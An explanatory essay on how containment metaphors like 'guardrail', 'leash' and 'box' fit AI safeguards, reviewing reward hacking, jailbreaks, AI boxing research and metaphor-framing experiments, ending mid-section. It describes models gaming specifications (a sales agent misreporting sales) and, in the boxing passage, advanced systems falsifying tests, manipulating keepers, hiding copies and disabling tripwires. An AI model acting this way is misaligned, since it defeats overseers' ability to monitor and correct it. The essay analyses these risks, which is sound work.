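# What containment metaphors for AI safeguards get wrong about capable optimizers

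## What guardrail, barrier, fence and leash mean, and what they name in AI systems

People who build, regulate and write about artificial intelligence often name its safety measures after things that hold something in or keep something out, such as guardrails, barriers, fences, leashes and boxes. These containment metaphors picture a piece of software, a rule or a human check as a physical object standing between an AI system and some harm. The neutral word is "safeguard". The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026), a survey published by the British government's science and technology department, defines it as "a protective measure intended to prevent an AI system from causing harm".

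The word "guardrail" can bring expectations from roads into discussions of AI. A road guardrail is a passive obstacle. It does not change in response to what hits it, and the vehicle that hits it was not looking for a gap. Some AI safeguards work under similar conditions, catching slips and stray errors. Others face a person or a process that tries many routes and keeps whichever one gets through, and the expectations may not hold there. The physical objects are also less simple than the metaphors suggest, so it helps to start with them.

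### The physical objects

The US Federal Highway Administration (FHWA), in *Guardrail Basics*, calls a guardrail "a safety barrier intended to shield a motorist who has left the roadway". That motorist has skidded or fallen asleep, and the rail's main job is to turn the car back toward the road, where the driver wants to be, before it reaches a tree, a pole or a steep slope. The rail is also a hazard. A joint task force of FHWA and AASHTO, the association of state highway officials, says in its *Safety Analysis of Extruding W-Beam Guardrail Terminal Crashes* that a road agency should install a guardrail only where hitting it carries less risk than hitting whatever stands behind it.

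Engineers know what a rail will hold because they crash vehicles into it. The current American rulebook for these tests is AASHTO's *Manual for Assessing Safety Hardware*, or MASH. According to the Iowa DOT, engineers usually test rails for fast roads by crashing a 2,420-pound car and a 5,000-pound pickup into them at 62 mph and an angle of 25 degrees. That speed and angle approximate the 85th percentile of real run-off-the-road impacts, and the two weights mark roughly the lightest and heaviest 5 percent of vehicles. Barriers meant for heavy vehicles must also redirect trucks of 22,000 or even 79,300 pounds at 15 degrees. The testers aim for the spot where the rail is most likely to fail.

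Given the percentiles, about 15 percent of these crashes happen faster than the test, and about 15 percent at a sharper angle. The engineers chose these limits because a rail for every conceivable crash would cost too much. The Iowa DOT says that "devices aren't designed to handle all possible conditions". Passing a crash test shows only that a rail works for vehicles of the stated weights at the stated speed and angle.

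A fence marks a boundary and closes it. A low garden fence mostly marks the boundary, since any adult could step over it. A stock fence has to stop animals, and how well it does so depends on the animal, since sheep are easier to contain than goats. A leash works only while someone strong enough holds it and pays attention. A box is closed on every side. "Barrier" is the loosest of these words, and highway engineers use it for steel rails, cables and concrete walls.

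Unlike "guardrail," the words "leash" and "fence" leave room for the restrained thing to have a will of its own, because a dog may pull at a leash and a goat may test a fence.

### What the words can lead people to expect

Applied to AI, these metaphors can lead readers to expect four things: that the threat is fixed, that failures are accidents people can see, that strength is a property of the obstacle, and that one installation serves everyone who passes. Whether readers form these expectations would have to be tested by experiment, but each can be checked against real roads, where they hold only in part.

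The threat a guardrail has to stop changes as vehicles change, and the tests have had to follow. According to TxDOT's *17.2 Roadside Safety Hardware Crash Criteria*, the main difference between MASH and the earlier rules is a bigger, taller test pickup, to match what people now drive. Electric vehicles have changed the threat again. In October 2023 engineers in Nebraska drove an electric pickup weighing over 7,000 pounds into a common type of guardrail at 60 mph. The truck tore through with little loss of speed, according to the University of Nebraska–Lincoln's *Nebraska experts weigh highway safety and electric vehicles* (2024). Kinetic energy is proportional to weight and to the square of speed, so on those figures the truck carried at least 30 percent more energy than the heaviest pickup in the standard test. A month earlier an electric sedan had lifted the same kind of rail and slid underneath.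 By July 2024 the university had run four such tests, and *Nebraska tests suggest U.S. highways not ready for widespread EV use* (2024) reports that all four raised concerns.

The threat to a real guardrail changes over time, but not in response to the guardrail. No one made that truck heavy to beat guardrails, and the next model will not be heavier because this one got through. Engineers can measure the new fleet, revise the test and rebuild, and the new rail will be about right for some years. That remedy is much weaker against an opponent who studies the new rail as soon as it goes up.

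The belief that failures are accidental and visible comes closest to the truth. A failed guardrail usually leaves bent steel and a damaged car, but bad installation or neglected upkeep can go unnoticed until somebody hits the rail, and crash records often lack detail. The FHWA task force started with 1,231 reported crashes into guardrail ends and reviewed only 161 in detail, most of them severe. It warned that even these could not show how often each kind of failure occurs. Some drivers also hit barriers on purpose. The US Army's engineering research centre sponsored the Nebraska tests partly because the military needs barriers against hostile vehicles. Designing a vehicle barrier for the gate of a base is a different problem from designing a rail for a bend, though the two may look alike.

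A guardrail's strength depends only partly on the rail itself. The same task force lists ditches, kerbs, uneven ground and steep slopes among the things that affect the outcome of a crash into a rail end. Before the 1950s, many rails ended in a bent piece of sheet metal with little anchorage. A car that hit such a rail well along its length would bounce safely back toward the road, but one that hit the same rail within about 30 feet of the end could break through, and one that hit the end head-on risked being speared.

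Guardrails have separate test levels for cars and for heavy trucks, so one installation can't serve all vehicles. Some end pieces, called "gating" terminals, are designed to give way like a gate and let a vehicle through, and the Iowa DOT counts them as working properly when they do. A stranger looking at the rail couldn't tell which crashes it was built to stop.

### What the words name in AI

In AI the same handful of words covers measures with little in common besides their purpose. The main ones are these.

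- **Refusal training.** Developers train the model on harmful requests, and on known attacks, so that it tends to decline them.
- **System prompts.** The company running a service puts standing instructions ahead of the conversation, such as an order to discuss only billing questions.
- **Input and output classifiers.** Separate programs score the text going into or coming out of the model and block what looks harmful. People also call them filters.
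- **Sandboxes.** A sandbox is a computing environment meant to keep a program from reaching anything outside it, for instance by cutting off the internet or limiting which files it can change.
- **Permission prompts.** An AI agent, meaning a model that can take actions with software tools, stops and asks a person before certain steps, such as deleting files or spending money.
- **Legal rules.** Legislators put duties on companies. The EU's AI Act, in force since 2024, sets transparency and safety requirements for general-purpose models, and California's SB 53 requires openness about safety frameworks and incidents.

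Only some of these safeguards resemble the thing they are named after. A sandbox is fairly close to a fence or a box, because it has an inside and an outside, and the boundary exists whatever the model does. A permission prompt is close to a leash, since both need a person at the other end. Refusal training is very different from both. It changes the model's own tendencies rather than putting a barrier between the model and the world, so what people call the guardrail and the thing it is supposed to stop are the same set of weights. A system prompt is text that the model reads and usually follows. A law affects the model only through the people who could be fined.

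These safeguards also have different drawbacks. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* rates content filters as very effective at reducing accidental harm and misuse, but notes that they need extra computing power and remain open to some attacks. It also calls sandboxing effective, though sandboxing stops the system from doing some of the jobs people wanted it for. Because single measures fall short, developers often combine several so that one failure is not enough to cause harm. This is called defence in depth, a term from military planning.

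"Guardrail" is used even more broadly. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) uses it for a second AI system that examines each action an agent proposes, estimates the probability of various harms, and decides whether to allow the action. Unlike a physical guardrail, this system judges each case separately. *The SMART+ Framework for AI Systems* (Kandikatla and Radeljić, 2025) counts human oversight, risk thresholds and automatic alerts as guardrails, and describes "adaptive guardrails" that govern how a company retrains and updates its system. When the word is used this broadly, readers learn that some precaution exists but very little about what kind. Writers disagree over which word would be better, but whichever word they choose, determining what a given safeguard can withstand requires knowing what it has to protect against.

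### Optimizers, proxies and loopholes

An optimizer is a process that compares many options and picks those that score highest on some measure. Comparing or trying options is called search. For example, a route planner considers many ways across town and returns the fastest.

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) uses a stricter definition, under which a system is an optimizer only if it searches internally and explicitly represents the objective it scores options against. The paper's counterexample is a bottle cap, which keeps water in the bottle very well but doesn't search for anything. Its designer did the searching earlier, by looking through possible designs for one that would hold water. Guardrails and most of the other objects behind the containment metaphors are like bottle caps in this sense, and they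 too can work well without being optimizers.

Computers can seldom directly measure what people want, so developers give optimizers a proxy, a measurable score that stands in for the real aim. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) uses r\*(x, y) for the true value of an answer y to the people who wanted it, given a request x, and r̃(x, y) for the proxy used in training. Nobody can observe r\* directly. The proxy is misspecified whenever it ranks answers in a different order from r\*.

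In a made-up example, a short, correct answer has a true value of 8 and a padded version 6, but the proxy scores them 7 and 9. A model that at first gives each answer half the time averages 8 on the proxy and 7 on true value. Training reinforces the answers that score higher on the proxy, so the model pads more often. By the time it pads nine answers in ten, its average true value has fallen to 6.2, but anyone watching only the proxy would think the model had improved, because its average there has risen to 8.8.

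This is reward hacking, in which a system earns a high training or test score by a route its developers did not intend. Padding is a real case. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the example of a language model that learns to write long explanations because its reward model, the program that grades its answers, associates length with quality. The problem may not be noticeable early in training, when answers that score well with the reward model generally are better.

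Reward hacking is a kind of specification gaming, which means meeting the letter of a stated goal while defeating its purpose. Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020), in *Specification gaming*, compare it to a student copying a classmate's homework to get the mark. Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026), in *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, built small office scenes where a model could game its task. In one, a customer service agent is supposed to offer every customer a link for rating its work, but can raise its average by leaving the link out when the customer is angry. In another, the file describing a task is empty, and the model can invent an answer in the right format because the checker looks only at the format. They count an action as gaming if it scores well but the developers or users did not intend it. The two terms overlap in practice.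 They point out that some writers use "reward hacking" only for what happens during training, while others use it for any exploitation of a score.

Another of their scenes shows why a list of prohibitions can fall short. On the last day of the quarter, a sales model cannot reach its quota with honest sales. Its inbox contains three other ways to get there: logging a colleague's sale as its own, selling a product it should no longer be selling, or selling at too steep a discount. A rule against taking colleagues' sales would leave the other two open. The remaining option most like the forbidden one is called the nearest unblocked strategy.

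A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to do what its safeguards are meant to prevent. Suppose a bank tells its chatbot never to recommend particular shares, and a customer keeps rewording the question until one version gets a recommendation. The customer searched for a way around the rule, while the model may have had no goal beyond answering the customer.

### Three different searchers

Three separate things can do the searching, so evidence about safeguards that comes from studying one of them may not apply to the others.

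The training process searches before the model is released. It repeatedly adjusts the model's internal numbers, or weights, and keeps the adjustments that raise the score. It has no intentions and no representation of the safeguard. If the grader has a flaw that raises the score, training may reinforce whatever behaviour happens to trigger it. Developers can fix this by patching the grader, though they may need to do so more than once.

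The model searches among plans and actions while carrying out a task. Hubinger and colleagues note that training is always an optimizer, but the network it produces may not be, and outward behaviour alone does not settle the question. For many practical purposes it doesn't need settling, because an agent that runs a command, reads the error message and tries another command is visibly searching, whatever is going on inside it. The tools, permissions and time that people give the agent limit this search, which is why sandboxes and permission prompts apply mainly to this kind of optimization.

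The outside attacker, which may be a person, a team or another program, searches for inputs that get the model to do something its safeguards should have stopped. An attack is adaptive when the attacker revises its attempts based on how the particular safeguard responds. Of all the searchers, an adaptive attacker is the least like the sleepy driver whom a guardrail keeps on the road at a bend. Classifiers and refusal training are the main defenses against outside attackers.

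A high jailbreak rate is evidence that a system handles hostile inputs poorly, but it is little evidence of whether the model would try to escape a sandbox if left alone. Reward hacking in training shows that the grader had an exploitable flaw. The finished model may or may not keep exploiting loopholes in ordinary use, so Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues measured behaviour after training separately. These searches for weaknesses can also combine. Training that rewards exploiting loopholes may produce a model more inclined to look for them, and an attacker can use one model to find weaknesses in another's safeguards.

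## How laboratories, lawyers and critics use the words

A speech, software manual or law article can show what its writer meant by "guardrail" and what the writer concluded from it, but not what readers understood by it. Many people who use these words explain them, and their explanations differ a good deal.

### "Guardrail" in politics and software

The comparison with roads is often deliberate. *Leashes, not guardrails* (2025), by the law professor Coglianese and the computer scientist Crum, quotes a McKinsey explainer that starts with highway barriers and then applies the idea to a company's AI tools. The paper also cites legal writing from 2020 and 2022 that used the word about regulation outside AI. After ChatGPT appeared, politicians began using it for almost any AI rule, and in 2023 the US Senate's majority leader, Chuck Schumer, asked for "government-imposed guardrails". A NOTUS reporter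 later built a database of what members of Congress had said and proposed about AI. The resulting article, *I Tried to Document How Every Member of Congress Feels About AI*, reports that Democrats mostly want more guardrails and Republicans mostly prefer a hands-off approach. "Guardrails" here means little more than "regulation", and a voter can be for or against them without having any particular safeguard in mind.

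Software engineers use the word "guardrail" more narrowly. *Large Language Model Safety* (2024), a survey of the field, defines guardrails as programmable constraints that sit between users and a language model. Its main example is NeMo Guardrails, a free toolkit from the chipmaker NVIDIA, which has topical guardrails to keep a conversation on its subject, safety guardrails against misinformation and offensive content, and security guardrails against running malicious code. NVIDIA's own documents, quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), sort the "rails" by position instead. An input rail can reject what the user typed or mask personal details in it, a dialog rail can skip the model and return a prepared answer, and a retrieval rail can discard a document that the system has fetched. Each of these rails inspects something and decides how to handle it, which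 a steel barrier beside a road does not do.

The survey also says that companies usually set guardrails through system prompts, and that these "force" the model to keep its output within limits. "Force" is too strong, because the model usually follows such instructions but not always. Kandikatla and Radeljić likewise write that guardrails give organisations "fail-safe mechanisms". In engineering, a fail-safe device goes into a safe state when it breaks, as a train's brakes come on when the air line bursts. A filter that misses a harmful answer lets it through, so it is not fail-safe in this sense. *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (2026) challenges such language with a proof that nobody can guarantee perfect guardrails in general, though developers can enforce some particular policies exactly.

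People who run AI agents themselves seem to expect less of guardrails. *Human Control Is the Anchor, Not the Answer* (2026) compares two Reddit forums, one for users of the OpenClaw agent and one about Moltbook, a social network for agents. The OpenClaw users talked about permissions, resource limits and how to undo damage, which the study sums up as "guardrails plus repair capacity". Planning for repairs implies that they expect guardrails to fail sometimes. On the Moltbook forum, discussion of control was mostly about how to interpret agents' posts and whom to credit or blame for them, and better permissions would do little to settle those questions.

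"Guardrails" has so many meanings that even specialists can misunderstand it. In the blog post *Guardrails*, Bryson (2024) recalls agreeing to review a book of the same name, expecting it to be at least partly about the guardrails on chatbots, but it was about guiding human decisions.

### How common each use is

Several researchers have coded or counted the language of AI debates, but they have mostly studied the words used for AI itself. Stone (2024), in *International AI Narratives Research*, coded 300,000 words of talk about AI by politicians, officials, companies, campaigners, academics and the public in the EU, Britain and the United States. Four metaphors dominated: a race, a journey, a war and a building. Industry speakers used the race metaphor most consistently. In one of Stone's examples, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told a US Senate committee that as companies race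 to be first, they should face testing at regular checkpoints and "appropriate guard rails should be put in place". In that sentence, guard rails are a way to make the race safer, and whether to race at all doesn't come up. The science policy scholar Jack Stilgoe objected similarly to a headline in which Amodei warned that AI without guardrails could be on a dangerous path. Stilgoe asked whether people on a dangerous path shouldn't move to a different one.

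Stone's results are for whole frames, not single words. *Narrative Frames* (Stone, 2026) offers a fuller coding scheme, with 49 frames drawn from a database of 685 metaphors and checked against 82 earlier studies, but the scheme does not itself provide counts. *Competing Visions of Ethical AI* (2026) tracks single words in OpenAI's publications. "Safety" was rare there from 2016 to 2018 and later became the term that covered most related concerns. "Policy" shifted from its technical sense, the rule by which a trained agent picks its actions, to its governmental one.

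Stilgoe's remark appears in Making Science Public's *Metaphors for AI* (2025), where Brigitte Nerlich surveyed dozens of recent studies and found no academic metaphor analysis that focused on "guardrails" or "alignment". Quotations from senators, companies and scholars therefore illustrate a range of meanings, but not how common each one is.

### From the AI box to "containment first"

"Containment" has a longer history in AI research, where the people who developed the idea expected that the contained system might resist. AI boxing means running a possibly dangerous system on equipment that leaves it few ways to affect the outside world, so that researchers can study it. Babcock, Kramar and Yampolskiy (2017), in *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Containment*, treat "boxing", "containment" and "confinement" as one idea. They assume that an advanced system with almost any goal will tend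 to seek self-preservation and more resources, and so might falsify its tests, manipulate its keepers or hide copies of itself. They consider unplugging the network insufficient because the system could still tamper with the monitoring. A tripwire, meaning an alarm that shuts the system down when it misbehaves, is useful only if the system can't find and remove it. They therefore want barriers inside the container as well as around it, and several different containment mechanisms.

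Babcock and colleagues also accept much of what sceptics had said. The novelist and mathematician Vernor Vinge called confinement "intrinsically impractical" in the long run. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, ran an "AI box experiment", playing the boxed system and trying to talk a human gatekeeper into releasing it. Babcock and colleagues infer from the experiment that the people around a box are a weak point. They conclude that containment is no long-term solution. Its purpose is to hold a system while researchers test it and build in sturdier properties, such as corrigibility, a disposition to help its makers find and fix its faults, or at least not to resist them.

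Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind who now runs Microsoft AI, brought the word "containment" to a wider public. Axios' *AI pioneer Mustafa Suleyman* (2023) noted that the word once stood for American policy towards the Soviet Union and is now most familiar from nuclear power. The difference matters here because Cold War containment meant decades of responses to a rival that was looking for a way out, which the material inside a reactor's shell does not do.

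In *AI can be an extraordinary force for good*, Suleyman (2023) defines containment as a set of technical, social and legal mechanisms for controlling a technology. He warns readers against imagining a "magic box" and explains containment with another metaphor, suggesting "a set of guardrails". The essay is about containing the spread of a whole technology through states and firms. Suleyman asks, for example, whether the technology's price is falling and whether a safer substitute exists, as one did when governments banned the refrigerant gases known as CFCs.

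In *Towards Humanist Superintelligence*, Suleyman (2025) asks how anyone will contain, "let alone" align, a system designed to keep getting smarter than people. He uses "contain" to mean secure and control the system, and "align" to mean make it care enough about humans not to harm them. Both tasks would go on forever because the system would keep changing. In a post on X, quoted in the article *Microsoft AI CEO*, he says containment has to come first, or alignment is "the equivalent of asking nicely".

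There is a good reason to put containment before alignment, since engineers can check what a program is able to reach more easily than they can check its goals. But containment that comes first must hold a capable system that nobody has yet aligned, which is the hardest case. Babcock and colleagues also put containment first, but only for the length of a test, which is much easier to defend than permanent containment. "Asking nicely" is a fair description of a system prompt but not of refusal training, which changes the model's weights. Suleyman also proposes building systems for particular fields, such as medicine, because he expects them to need less containment.

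### Leashes instead of guardrails

Coglianese and Crum would give up the word "guardrail", at least for regulation. They use it to mean a fixed rule that marks out the permitted course in advance, such as a ban on a particular use or a mandatory standard for training data. Their main objection is that AI takes too many forms, serves too many purposes and changes too fast for such rules, and that firms know more about it than regulators do. They add that a roadside rail protects people "without any further human involvement", so the word suggests that the work ends at installation. Highway engineers do have to inspect their rails and retest them as vehicles change, but most people may not picture that work when they hear the word.

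A leash gives a dog room to explore but protects bystanders only while someone holds it. Proponents of the leash metaphor call its legal counterpart management-based regulation. The law requires a firm to work out how its AI could do harm, write its own plan for preventing that, follow the plan, keep records and possibly submit to audits. Proponents say this approach has worked in other fields, citing less toxic air pollution in American states that required prevention plans and less foodborne illness under a similar rule for food producers. On this view, more powerful AI needs stronger controls, and so does any AI used around vulnerable people.

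They object to a style of lawmaking, not to filters or sandboxes. They expect a firm under a leashing requirement to install its own "internal guardrails". They also accept a few fixed rules for well-understood dangers, such as requiring a chatbot to point to a crisis line when a user asks how to commit self-harm. They read the EU's AI Act as already mixing the two styles, since it bans certain uses outright and requires risk management throughout the life of high-risk systems.

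A leash answers part of the objection from search, because the person holding it can notice a new trick and respond. One argument against guardrails is also about search, though its proponents don't put it that way. Suppose a regulator forbids developers to use race as a variable. A model can still learn to discriminate through postcodes, which often correlate with race. Training can find this nearest unblocked strategy without anyone intending it. A firm has a chance of catching the problem if it has to keep checking for discriminatory results, but not if it only has to delete a column of data.

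But the person holding the leash may not be watching. Coglianese and Crum describe a 2018 crash in Arizona in which a self-driving test car killed a pedestrian. The car's software detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact but could not determine what she was. The human driver who should have taken over was allegedly watching television on a phone. Establishing how typical such lapses are would require records of supervision.

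Firms can also search for gaps. Coglianese and Crum warn that companies may "go through the motions", producing the required plans just to have them on file. Those plans are then a proxy for good management, and a firm that satisfies the auditor without managing any risk has gamed its specification. Coglianese and Crum's remedy is for regulators or outside auditors to oversee the firms, so the approach also depends on those outside overseers.

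The dog metaphor also leaves out strangers. Coglianese and Crum allow for a dog trained to bite, a badly trained dog, and a dog that disobeys its handler, but a jailbreak is more like a passer-by coaxing an obedient dog into something its owner forbade. Their proposals address this better than the metaphor does, since they suggest that regulators could require red-teaming, in which testers play the attacker.

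### Whether to drop the word

Staff at dxw, a British digital agency, argued on Slack about the word "guardrails" and then published both sides in *Do we need to stop talking about 'AI guardrails'?* Critics of the word said that a physical rail is predictable and shows its damage, while an AI guardrail may be only a firm request in a prompt, or a second AI checking the first. They said clients who hear the word believe the bad thing can't happen, when nobody knows how likely it is. They wanted to talk to clients about threats, controls and acceptable risk instead, as they would with any other software.

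Defenders of the word replied that physical guardrails are imperfect too, since people climb over balcony rails and motorway barriers rust. They argued that both physical and AI guardrails have improved and will keep improving, and that the word is too well established to replace. Everyone eventually agreed that dxw should be open with clients about the risks, whatever it called the safeguards.

The balcony example helps the critics more than the defenders. A balcony rail protects people who stumble, and nobody expects it to stop someone who means to climb over. Likewise, motorway barriers got better at stopping cars whose drivers were not looking for weaknesses in them. The critics' best point, however, is that failure rates are missing, and new vocabulary would not supply them, since a client who hears that "controls are in place" knows no more than one who hears about guardrails.

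The choice of words also matters to lawyers because courts in many countries read legal terms by their ordinary meaning. If a statute used "guardrail" or "containment" without defining it, the everyday image could influence a judgment. In *AI is Like…* (2023), a review for the legal think tank LawAI, Matthijs Maas collected 55 analogies for AI and traced how such comparisons affect policy. For example, the American military's habit of calling the internet a "space" supported the creation of a separate command for it. All 55 analogies describe AI, its uses or its effects rather than safeguards, but several bear on what a safeguard would have to face. Calling AI an "optimization process" points policymakers to wrong targets and reward hacking, while calling it a "tool" points them to ordinary questions of reliability. LawAI holds that a metaphor can be more or less suitable for a purpose but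 not exactly wrong. It doesn't ask people to give up analogies, but warns that one can become so familiar that people forget there were others.

Some critics go much further and want people to stop using analogies for AI risk almost entirely. They complain that speakers pick the comparison that suits their conclusion. A speaker can compare raising an AI to raising a chimpanzee, which can maul its keeper once it is grown, or just as easily to raising a golden retriever. The chimpanzee shows that a gentle upbringing can end badly, but it is not evidence that this is likely with AI, and listeners may mistake it for evidence. These critics prefer direct claims about how the systems work. Others answer that most people need something concrete, that forecasts about future AI rely on comparisons whether or not forecasters admit it, and that the honest approach is to offer two rival analogies and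 explain which one fits better.

That criticism also applies to containment metaphors. The word "guardrail" may help a newcomer understand what a filter is for, but it isn't evidence that the filter works.

### Other pictures

Anthropic's constitution, which sets out the values and character the company wants its Claude models to have, compares itself to a trellis rather than a cage. The image suits training, which shapes what a model tends to do without blocking other actions, and it leaves the developer responsible, as the gardener. But a gardener can see the whole plant, whereas training may strengthen a habit that no one has noticed. A trellis also can't block anything, and Anthropic doesn't rely on it alone. The same document lists a few things Claude must never do.

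An immune system is a much better metaphor for a filter under attack than a steel rail is, because it responds to attacks, remembers past infections and works in layers, while germs evolve ways around it. An allergy even resembles a filter that blocks harmless questions. But the metaphor doesn't fit reward hacking well, because germs come from outside the body and reward hacking arises inside the developer's own training run. It is also a poor guide to who should answer for a failure, since nobody designed the immune system and nobody is at fault for catching a cold.

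The term "arms race" makes the adaptive attacker explicit. But it also suggests that no defence holds for long, a claim that needs testing for each safeguard. It implies an enemy too, and the training process isn't one. Listeners assign responsibility to whoever they think the enemy is. Stone argues that campaigners who talk of war over AI seldom name a convincing opponent, so the public assumes it is a foreign state, which makes the companies' case for racing ahead sound reasonable.

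The tax code may be the closest match for written rules and scores. The security writer Bruce Schneier treats tax loopholes as bugs in a kind of software and tax avoidance schemes as exploits. Taxpayers and their accountants compare many arrangements and choose the one that costs least within the letter of the law. They need no malice, and when legislators close one loophole, the accountants look for the next. Specification gaming works almost exactly this way, but the comparison is weaker in other respects. Fines can deter a taxpayer but not a training process, and an agent can try more variations in an afternoon than an accountant could in a year. A machine with no network connection has no wording to exploit, so the comparison is of little use for sandboxes. People blame both the legislators who drafted a loophole and the taxpayers who used it. With reward hacking, there are fewer parties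 to blame, because the same developer wrote the rule and built the system that exploits it.

### Who gets the blame

According to one line of criticism, better metaphors for search have a drawback, because the more initiative a word attributes to the machine, the easier it is to forget the people who built it. *Method, Mind, and Morality* (2026), a study of how people make sense of AI, cites Johnson and Verdicchio's argument that an AI system includes human actors as well as software, and that debates about risk can mistake the machine's autonomy for the human autonomy behind the harm. Making Science Public gives "hallucination" as an example of a word that shifts blame from developers to models. It also reports a radiology study which found that calling an AI an "ally" lets responsibility shift away from the doctor, while calling it a "tool" keeps responsibility with the doctor. Stone analyses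 a European Parliament text that describes AI progress as surging like a flood, and points out that the text presents nobody as having caused it.

The word "escape" can also shift blame from the developer to the model. If an agent in a test environment reaches the internet, saying "the model escaped" makes the model the culprit, while saying "the company left a connection open" describes the same event and identifies who could have prevented it. Calling a safeguard a "guardrail" can similarly shift blame to an outside attacker who gets past it, by casting the attacker as a reckless driver and the developer as the highway department.

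Leaving out what the model did would also lose information that engineers need. If the agent reached the internet on its first ordinary request, closing the connection probably solves the problem, but if forty commands failed before one worked, there may well be other openings. A useful account would state what the agent tried, who set up the environment, and what they knew beforehand.

Even when a machine acts on its own initiative, people can still be responsible for what it does. A dog has a will of its own, but people blame the owner when it slips its leash and bites a child. LawAI lists "animal" among the analogies for AI and notes that it raises questions of legal liability. *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* uses mathematics to reach a similar position, that a developer can't escape responsibility either by promising a perfect guardrail or by pointing out that perfect guardrails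 are impossible.

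## Experiments on whether a metaphor changes what people expect

Researchers can test whether a word such as "guardrail" gives people false expectations by giving two groups texts that differ by only a word or two and comparing their answers to the same questions. The best-known experiments of this kind are about crime, and the dispute over them shows how small a metaphor's effect can be.

### Crime as a beast or a virus

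In *Metaphors We Think With*, Thibodeau and Boroditsky (2011) began by asking 28 people what a city should do about a literal wild beast or virus. Everyone who imagined a beast wanted to catch it and then kill or cage it, while everyone who imagined a virus wanted to find its source and stop it spreading. The psychologists then tested whether these ideas would carry over to crime.

In the first experiment, 485 students read a paragraph about rising crime in the fictional city of Addison. Half read that crime was a wild beast preying on the city and half that it was a virus infecting the city, with identical crime figures. The students wrote down what Addison should do, and two coders, who didn't know which version each student had read, sorted the answers into enforcement (more police, harsher sentences) and social reform (better schools, more jobs). Of the students who read about a beast,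 74% proposed enforcement, compared with 56% of those who read about a virus. Only 3% said the metaphor had influenced them, while most pointed to the statistics.

The next experiment tested 253 people online and changed only one word. The gap was nearly as large, at 71% to 54%. In another version, participants chose what to investigate before giving advice, and 40% of the beast group picked the police or the prisons, compared with 22% of the virus group.

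The effect disappeared when participants supplied a synonym for "beast" or "virus" and then read a report containing neither word. It also disappeared when the metaphor came in the last sentence of the report instead of the first. Thibodeau and Boroditsky conclude that a metaphor gives readers a structure for interpreting what they read next. Their report left room for interpretation, since a phrase like "defense systems have weakened" suits an animal attack as well as an infection. If they are right, "guardrail" should influence readers most when an article introduces a safeguard by that name and then describes it vaguely.

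### The failed replications and the reply

*Natural Language Metaphors Covertly Influence Reasoning* (Thibodeau and Boroditsky, 2013) found a similar effect when people chose from a list of policies instead of writing their own. *When Do Natural Language Metaphors Influence Reasoning?* (Steen, Reijnierse and Burgers, 2014) reported four experiments based on that version, adding a text that called crime simply a "problem" and others that left out supporting phrases such as the one about defense systems. It found no effect of the metaphor in any of the four.

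The first three experiments, one in the Netherlands and two in the United States, had about 250 participants each. That was enough to detect a medium-sized effect but not a small one, so the fourth had 1,026. The researchers scored each person's top two policies from 0 (both reform) to 2 (both enforcement). The averages in the fourth experiment were 1.05 for "beast", 1.09 for "virus" and 1.10 for "problem". In the two experiments that asked for opinions before and after the text, reading about crime moved people towards enforcement whichever word they saw.

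In reply, Thibodeau and Boroditsky (2015) argued in *Measuring Effects of Metaphor in a Dynamic Opinion Landscape* that the scoring was out of date. One of the five policies combined neighbourhood watches with community outreach. On a scale from 0 (pure reform) to 100 (pure enforcement), people had rated it 59 a few years earlier, but a new group rated it 37 in 2014. They reanalysed the fourth experiment, counting this policy as reform and using only each person's first choice, and the beast group was 4.9 points more likely to choose enforcement. In their new experiment, with 526 people, the gap was 5.1 points.

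Rescoring an experiment after seeing the results gives only weak evidence for an effect, even when new ratings support the change. The disputed neighbourhood policy also accounted for most of the difference. A further test gives better evidence because it left that policy out and offered only two choices, more street patrols or better schools. Of those who read "beast", 61.0% chose patrols, compared with 53.4% of those who read "virus". With 521 participants, a difference that large would occur by chance alone about 4 times in 100.

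The metaphor's estimated effect was much smaller in the 2015 data than in the 2011 experiments. In 2011, changing the metaphor made more difference to participants' answers than whether they were Republicans or Democrats. In the 2015 data, the metaphor shifted answers by roughly 5 to 7 points, while the gap between Republicans and everyone else was 10 to 20 points.

Thibodeau and Boroditsky also objected to using "problem" as a neutral comparison. When people rated how severe each word made crime sound, "problem" scored 58 out of 100, against almost 80 for "beast" and "virus", so replacing either metaphor with "problem" also makes crime sound less severe. The objection is fair, and it applies to any attempt to find a neutral word for an AI safeguard. But it doesn't explain why "beast" and "virus" produced similar results under the original scoring.

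### The average effect

*Metaphorical framing in political discourse through words vs. concepts* (Brugman, Burgers and Vis, 2019) pooled 91 experiments with 34,783 participants. Each experiment concerned politics and compared a metaphorical message with a non-metaphorical one. The paper excluded the 2011 crime experiments because they had no non-metaphorical version.

On average, a metaphor moved people 0.11 standard deviations in the direction it suggested. With an effect that size, a randomly chosen reader of the metaphor would lean further that way than a randomly chosen reader of the other version about 53 times in 100, compared with 50 if the metaphor had no effect.

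The average combines quite different results. The effect was 0.04 in experiments where the metaphor was limited to individual words. It was 0.22 where the metaphor shaped the whole message, as when a news story treats an election as a military campaign and dwells on each side's tactics. On this evidence, a passing mention of guardrails would have much less effect than an article that describes AI throughout as a fast car on a dangerous road.

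People's beliefs also changed more than their attitudes. Metaphorical words alone had an effect of 0.27 on beliefs, such as how serious a threat is or who is to blame, and 0.03 on attitudes, such as support for a policy. What someone expects a safeguard to do is a belief, so the larger figure is probably the better guide here. It is also less certain, because it comes from 16 studies and its plausible range is 0.06 to 0.48. Brugman and colleagues found no reliable effect on intentions, meaning what people said they would do, though only ten studies measured them.

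These averages may be slightly too high. Journal studies reported larger effects (0.13) than dissertations and conference papers did (0.05), possibly because some weaker results never reached a journal. However, the difference was only marginally significant, and other checks for publication bias gave mixed results.

### What drivers infer from a name

Road-safety researchers have studied a case closer to AI safeguards, the names of car systems that steer and control speed while the driver keeps watch. *What's in a name?* (Teoh, 2020) reports an Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) telephone survey of 2,005 American drivers. Each driver heard two of five product names, chosen at random, and was told nothing else about the systems.

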